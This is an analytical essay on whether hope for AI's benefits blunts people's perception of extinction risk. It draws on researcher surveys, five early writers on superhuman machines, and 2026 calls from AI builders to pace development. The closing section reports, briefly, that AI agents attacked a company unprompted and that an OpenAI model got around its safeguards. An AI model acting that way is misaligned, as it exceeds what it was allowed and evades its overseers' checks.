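These figures mix extinction with outcomes that people would survive, and the 10% who replied may be more or less worried than those who did not. They also don't show what the hopeful researchers thought, but the 2023 survey did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

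Suppose the latest respondents included the same share of optimists, 68%. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the two groups add up to 119%, so at least 19% of all respondents would belong to both. That would be more than a quarter of the optimists. Hope, or at least optimism, evidently does not prevent people from seeing a substantial chance of extinction.

Hope could make researchers give extinction lower odds, but comparing optimists with pessimists in the 2023 survey would not show whether it does. The survey asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so someone who gave 95% to the good outcomes had at most 5% left for extinction. This format makes optimists look less worried whether or not their wishes affect their judgement. The survey also measured what people expect, and a researcher may put the chance of a good outcome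 at 90% without being especially excited about it.

A smaller poll by the publication Cybernews, run from 1 to 9 October 2026, asked 103 AI researchers separate questions about AI's benefits and harms. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run. In 63.7% of answers, researchers rated it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The two groups overlapped.

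These percentages correspond to about 50 hopeful researchers and 65 worried ones, so at least 12 people were both. The totals don't determine how hope and worry were related, because all three rows of the table would produce the published percentages.

| Possible relation | Worried among the 50 hopeful | Worried among the other 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful people worry much less | 12 (24%) | 53 (100%) |
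| No relation | 32 (64%) | 33 (62%) |
| Hopeful people worry much more | 50 (100%) | 15 (28%) |

The first row shows the most extreme result we would expect if the complacency claim were right. Only individual researchers' answers could show which row is closest to the truth.

The general public also combines worry with appreciation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News. Of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence about hope, because finding a chatbot helpful is very different from hoping for an end to disease. The blogger finds it striking that people who expect catastrophe keep using chatbots. But one person quitting would hardly slow AI down, so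 their continued use may show helplessness more than complacency.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He may be right, but he also has reason to want this to be true, and an interview can't show how much that affects his belief. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety team members are overrepresented.

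### What a correlation cannot show

If a survey did measure hope and perceived risk in the same people and found that hopeful people saw more danger, that would not necessarily refute the complacency claim. In an invented example, Ruth thinks AI will be very powerful. Before she read about the cure, she put the chance of extinction at 30%, and the hope of being cured has lowered her estimate to 20%. Her neighbour Sam thinks AI is mostly hype, so he expects no cure and puts the chance of extinction at 2%. In a survey, Ruth would be the more hopeful of the two and her estimate would be ten times Sam's, even though hope has made her less cautious.

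The opposite result would be just as hard to interpret. If hopeful people saw less danger, hope might have calmed them. Or they might have concluded for good reasons that AI was fairly safe, and become hopeful as a result. A general trust in technology could also lead to both the hope and the lower sense of danger.

Researchers could survey the same people repeatedly to see whether people's hope rose before their estimate of the danger fell. Even then, another event, such as a reassuring news story, might have caused both.

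An experiment that adapted the Oregon design would give a clearer answer. Researchers could ask people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, then give a random half of them an account of the diseases it might cure, with nothing about safety. The other half would read something unrelated, and everyone would then estimate the probability again. If the first group's estimates fell further, the account of the cures would have caused the difference. Researchers could also check whether the effect was larger in people like Ruth, who need the cure. If the effect were as small as the 0.20 standard deviations that Krizan and Windschitl found for realistic events, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would still measure only the effect of a few minutes' reading, whereas Moravec and Yudkowsky had hoped since childhood.

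## What the five cases have in common and where they differ

That experiment could measure the effect of a few minutes' reading, but the evidence about hopes that lasted decades is what hopeful people wrote and did. Yudkowsky's column covers only 1996 to 1999, before he became cautious.

| | Good | Vinge | Moravec | De Garis | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hope** | Utopia, fast medical progress, survival | Immortality, minds that truly know one another | Machine descendants, long retirement, resurrection | Godlike machines exploring the universe | Immortality for himself, later the Singularity for its own sake |
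| **Danger named** | Extermination, machines seizing power | Extinction, or life as the animals of superior minds | Takeover by machines that evolved in space | War over artilects, killing billions | None in 1996, then nanotechnology and machines that need people's atoms |
| **Dates and odds** | Machine by 1978 (his 1962 guess), no odds of extermination | Singularity between 2005 and 2030, no odds of extinction | Human-level robots by 2040, takeover at least 50% likely | War "almost inevitable" by 2100, extermination perhaps "remote" | AI by 2005 to 2010, no settled odds |
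| **Can people stop it?** | No, by 1998 | No | No, but they can steer it | Perhaps for a few decades at a time | Not for ever, so delay is pointless |
| **How bad is the loss?** | An empty world is better than a miserable one (1970) | Very bad, with no consolation | Hardly a loss, since the machines are descendants | The worst calamity in history, but perhaps worth it | Bearable if something greater follows |
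| **Advice** | Build the machine early, discuss safeguards | Amplify human intelligence, keep funding AI | Write good laws for robots, pay everyone a pension | Hold a worldwide debate | Hurry, and evade regulation |
| **Conduct** | Wrote about the machine | Wrote, taught and lectured | Built robots | Built artificial brains | Planned to build the AI |

All five expected a great deal from the machines, and none of them, including Yudkowsky in the 1990s, asked the builders to stop. They disagreed most about how bad it would be if machines replaced people.

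### Noticing the danger

Good, Vinge, Moravec and de Garis all had great hopes and still described the end of humanity, so hope does not always keep a writer from seeing the danger. Yudkowsky, by contrast, blames his hopes for his failure to see it. Good's 1962 chapter, where he was most hopeful and left out extermination, is weaker evidence that hope can have this effect.

The four-to-one split among these cases makes the complacency claim look weaker than it is, because a historian who looks for early warnings of extinction will find the people who gave them and miss the hopeful writers who never considered extinction. Suppose 100 hopeful people wrote about superhuman machines before 2005, and hope blinded 90 of them to the danger. The other ten could still have written all four warnings.

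Yudkowsky's testimony therefore deserves extra weight. He is the only one of the five who described hope keeping the thought of extinction out of his own mind, although he wrote from memory and wanted to teach a lesson. His account is evidence that hope can hide the danger, but five writers are too few to show how often it does.

### Estimating it

Hope seems to have had little influence on what these writers thought would happen or when. Vinge dreaded a fast transition but predicted one, and Moravec twice pushed back the date he expected for the machines he longed for. Only Moravec gave odds of a machine takeover, and he put them high.

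Hope influenced how Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky thought the machines would behave. In 1962 Good expected the American and Russian oracles to unite the world and still obey the United Nations. Moravec expected a painless takeover by machines that would stay interested in people. Yudkowsky felt sure that the Powers would be ethical. Each thought the machines would otherwise be far beyond human understanding or control, yet predicted that they would behave as he wanted.

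One reason may be that the other forecasts could be checked against data. Moravec could plot a century of computer prices, and a bad fit would have shown on the graph. Nobody had met a superhuman machine, so there was no evidence to correct a flattering guess about its character. The laboratory results also suggest this, since wishes sway people's outright predictions more than their stated probabilities.

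Vinge and de Garis mostly avoided this mistake. Vinge told readers to think about how people treat animals, though three years later he preferred the more comforting example of bacteria. De Garis thought it naive to expect a machine that could alter itself to obey. Three of the five writers therefore provide some support for the claim, but only for one kind of estimate.

### Judging how bad it would be

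What a writer hoped for mattered more at this link than how strongly he hoped. Ruth, the programmer who wants a cure for her muscle disease, can get it only if people survive, so her hope gives her a reason to fear extinction. Someone who hopes that great minds will one day exist can get his wish even if humans go extinct.

Yudkowsky moved from one kind of hope to the other. In 1996 he expected to live forever among the Powers. By 1998 he no longer counted on that, and he wrote that year that he could accept the death of the whole human race. Moravec now wants nothing from the machines for himself and still accepts that they will replace people. Neither man's calm about extinction depended on a cure or a longer life, the hopes people usually have in mind when they make the complacency claim.

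For Moravec the claim is also nearly true by definition. Anyone who hopes that machines will replace humanity already finds the replacement acceptable, so the hope can hardly have caused that opinion. But a person can hope for such machines without accepting human extinction. De Garis longed for artilects at least as much as Moravec longed for mind children, and he still called human extinction the worst calamity in history. Vinge offered no consolation either. Good's remark about the zombie world came from his low opinion of past societies, so it is evidence for neither side.

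### Acting on it

The complacency claim has the most support here, because all five writers gave advice that was mild compared with the dangers they described. In 1965 Good wanted the machine built early, although he had no method for keeping it docile. Vinge warned of extinction and asked for more projects that would bring the Singularity closer. Moravec thought the laws for robots were the most important work in history, but he spent his career on the robots themselves. De Garis kept building, and Yudkowsky still wanted to hurry for several years after writing "we're dead".

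Hope is only one possible reason for this. Good and Yudkowsky feared another catastrophe that the machine might prevent. Good, Vinge and Moravec also said at some point that nobody could stop the process, and people who believe that have little reason to propose a ban, whatever they hope for.

Fatalism and hope lead to different conduct once a person has decided not to resist. If nothing anyone does can change when the machines arrive, fatalism alone gives no reason to help build them. Moravec told an interviewer that he was helping the robot revolution along every day, so he needed some further motive. It might have been hope, but it might also have been a salary or a love of robots.

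Good in 1998 is the closest of the five to a pure fatalist. He had apparently lost his hope and recommended nothing, so hope is not the only reason people fail to act. De Garis, by contrast, is the clearest example of hope overriding caution. Part of him thought there would be no problem if all the builders stopped, but he gave several reasons for carrying on. Someone with no hope for artilects could have given most of them, but not the last, that he wanted artilects to exist.

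Hope could also produce fatalism. Someone who wants the machine has a motive to believe that nobody could prevent it, since the belief excuses him. But Good still believed this after he lost hope, so the belief is not always an excuse.

Fatalism also justifies less than these writers thought, since people may be able to delay what they cannot prevent for ever.

### One belief behind both feelings

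All five thought that machines would soon become far more capable than people. A machine that can cure any disease can probably also create one, so a person who believes in its power has more reason for both hope and fear. The two would then appear in the same essays even if hope made people less afraid.

The example of Ruth and her neighbour Sam, who thinks AI is mostly hype, showed this with two people. The invented numbers below show that a whole survey can mislead in the same way.

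| Opinion of AI | Attitude | People | Average estimate of the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very powerful | Hopeful | 80 | 20% |
| Very powerful | Not hopeful | 20 | 30% |
| Mostly hype | Hopeful | 20 | 1% |
| Mostly hype | Not hopeful | 80 | 2% |

The 100 hopeful people give an average estimate of 16.2%, and the other 100 give 7.6%, because most of the hopeful people also take AI seriously. But among people who agree about AI's power, the hopeful ones give lower estimates, by a third in one group and by half in the other. A pollster who asked only about hope and extinction would find hopeful people twice as worried and miss this difference.

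Each writer is best compared with himself at another time, since none of them seems to have lost his belief in the machines' power. Comparing Vinge with a public that had never heard of the Singularity would repeat the pollster's mistake. Good's hope faded between 1965 and 1998 while his fear grew, as the complacency claim would predict, although his fear may have come first and caused him to lose hope. Yudkowsky's fear grew between 1996 and 2002 while he remained hopeful, so fear can grow without hope fading. Vinge held both hope and fear for decades.

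The shared belief in AI's power can't explain Moravec's attitude. He was as sure of that power as anyone and thought a machine takeover more likely than not, but the prospect did not frighten him. Belief in AI's power affects what people expect to happen, but they may still disagree about whether to mind it.

### How far five writers should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new information, gives a rough idea of how much evidence these cases provide. As an illustration, suppose that 60% of people who write at length about superhuman machines would mention extinction if hope had no effect, and that under a moderate form of the complacency claim, hope cuts this to 45%. Suppose also that a reader starts with 50% confidence in the claim.

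A hopeful writer is then 60/45, or 1.33, times as likely to mention extinction if the claim is false. With four independent writers, the evidence is 1.33⁴, or about 3.2, times as likely if the claim is false, so the reader's confidence in the claim falls to 1/(1 + 3.2), or 24%. Yudkowsky's silence about extinction in 1996 had a 55% chance if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which raises the reader's confidence to 30%.

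But the four were not independent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge quotes Good's argument and cites Moravec. Good had worked with Turing, who warned on the radio of machine rule. The claim is about whether hopeful people notice a danger for themselves, and someone who has already read about it doesn't need to. Fame is a further problem. An essay that raises both the hope of paradise and the threat of extinction is more memorable than one that raises only one of them, so readers may remember these writers partly because they were ambivalent.

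| How much the four warnings are worth | Confidence after the warnings | Confidence after Yudkowsky's silence too |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent warnings | 24% | 30% |
| Two | 36% | 44% |
| One | 43% | 51% |
| None, because the writers are famous for warning | 50% | 58% |

The last row gives Yudkowsky too much weight, since he is interesting for a similar reason and we should discount his silence too. Two independent warnings seems a fair guess, which would move a reader who began at 50% to 44%, and one who began at 80% to 76%.

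A cruder claim does much worse. If hope cut the share of writers who mention extinction from 60% to 10%, one independent warning from a hopeful writer would lower a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 14%, and a second would lower it to 3%. Anyone who says that hopeful people almost never see the danger has to argue that these writers are rare exceptions, whom historians found because they were looking for them. That could be true, but showing it would require finding the many hopeful writers who didn't mention extinction.

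### One religious story?

Some scholars think that the hope and the fear are parts of one old story. Robert Geraci, who studies religion, compared the books of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In a passage that Thelot quotes in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), he called the future they imagined a "fantastic paradise". Thelot adds the fear to the comparison and describes six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence nearly destroys humanity, and a few researchers save it by giving the machine the right values.

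If this is right, ambivalence is not evidence against the complacency claim. The plot needs an ordeal, so the writers would have mentioned extinction however clearly they saw the risk. The story could also make people careless, because they won't try hard to prevent an ordeal that they think has to come before paradise. Yudkowsky came close to this attitude when he asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater.

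In an apocalypse, people pass through an ordeal to reach paradise. Moravec and de Garis fit this pattern fairly well. Moravec describes a long retirement, an end of the world and then the resurrection of the dead, although his ordeal is supposed to be painless. De Garis describes a great war before the artilects arrive, and he called Cosmism a religion for scientists. Good doesn't fit, because he thought people would get either Utopia or extermination, depending on the aim they gave the machines. Yudkowsky's 1996 vision had the paradise without the ordeal, and Vinge ended by refusing to say which of the two he was describing.

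Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but that doesn't follow from a resemblance. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Any warning of a great danger with a possible remedy will have some of the six stages.

Thelot cites better evidence, a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the end of the world was near. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date, including Good, whose prediction for 1978 did not come true. But it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

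### Builders who ask for a slower pace

In 2026 people who build AI began to ask for a way to slow it down. Good, Vinge, Moravec and de Garis had not asked for one, and neither had Yudkowsky in the 1990s. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. It begins with the hope that AI could help to create "a dramatically better future", then warns that AI's abilities might outrun people's capacity to understand or control it. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Vinge had argued that the same pressure made the Singularity impossible to prevent. The signatories treated it as a problem to solve, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

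Gold (2026), in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the letter as a request to slow AI down, which goes further than the text. The signatories asked for a way to slow AI down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This made it easy for people to sign for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the letter and took it as proof that many employees were terrified. Some clearly were, but people who were not terrified could also have signed.

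Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed the letter and went further two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated half a century ago. He has much the same hope as Ruth, and he runs one of the companies that could fulfil it. If longing for cures usually made people careless, it would probably have made him careless too.

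Yet he wrote that the industry must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

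He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The explanation is reasonable, but a hopeful person would also find it convenient. He changed his mind after an accident at a rival company, so his case is evidence that a fright can change a person's hope, but weaker evidence about how hope affects people beforehand.

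Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation. By then Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow.

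These drawbacks are real, but they are small compared with the danger he describes. In September he had hoped to gain an extra year or two. At 14 days per model, it would take 26 models to gain one year. With the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that he suggested, it would take four to six models, provided that companies didn't use the time to get ahead with other work. Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban any AI too powerful for people to control, thinks slowing down is not enough.

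Money also complicates the comparison. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the September essay for marketing. A company near the front also loses less from a slowdown that binds everybody. But OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has moved in the same direction. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence.

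The old disagreement about succession has also come back. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lotz writes that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, which is close to what Moravec once expected of his tame robots. Amodei rejected the idea in a reply quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

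Amodei's optimism is more open to question when he estimates the danger. In the November essay he rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. He is right that a builder can change the odds, and he has working models to test, which Good and Moravec did not. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the happy outcome without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no reason to be sure that the company would notice in time. Three of the early writers were also most confident about how the machines would turn out, the question on which they had the least evidence.

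Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", giving the fatalist's reason and the hopeful person's reason together. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him in January calling the coming passage "inevitable", but he still asked for a slower pace in September, so he at least seems to think people can delay what they can't prevent. To find out which reason weighs more, thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country and company joined it. A yes would mean that rivalry keeps him building, while a no would mean that he is driven by hope for the benefits or confidence that Anthropic can build AI safely.
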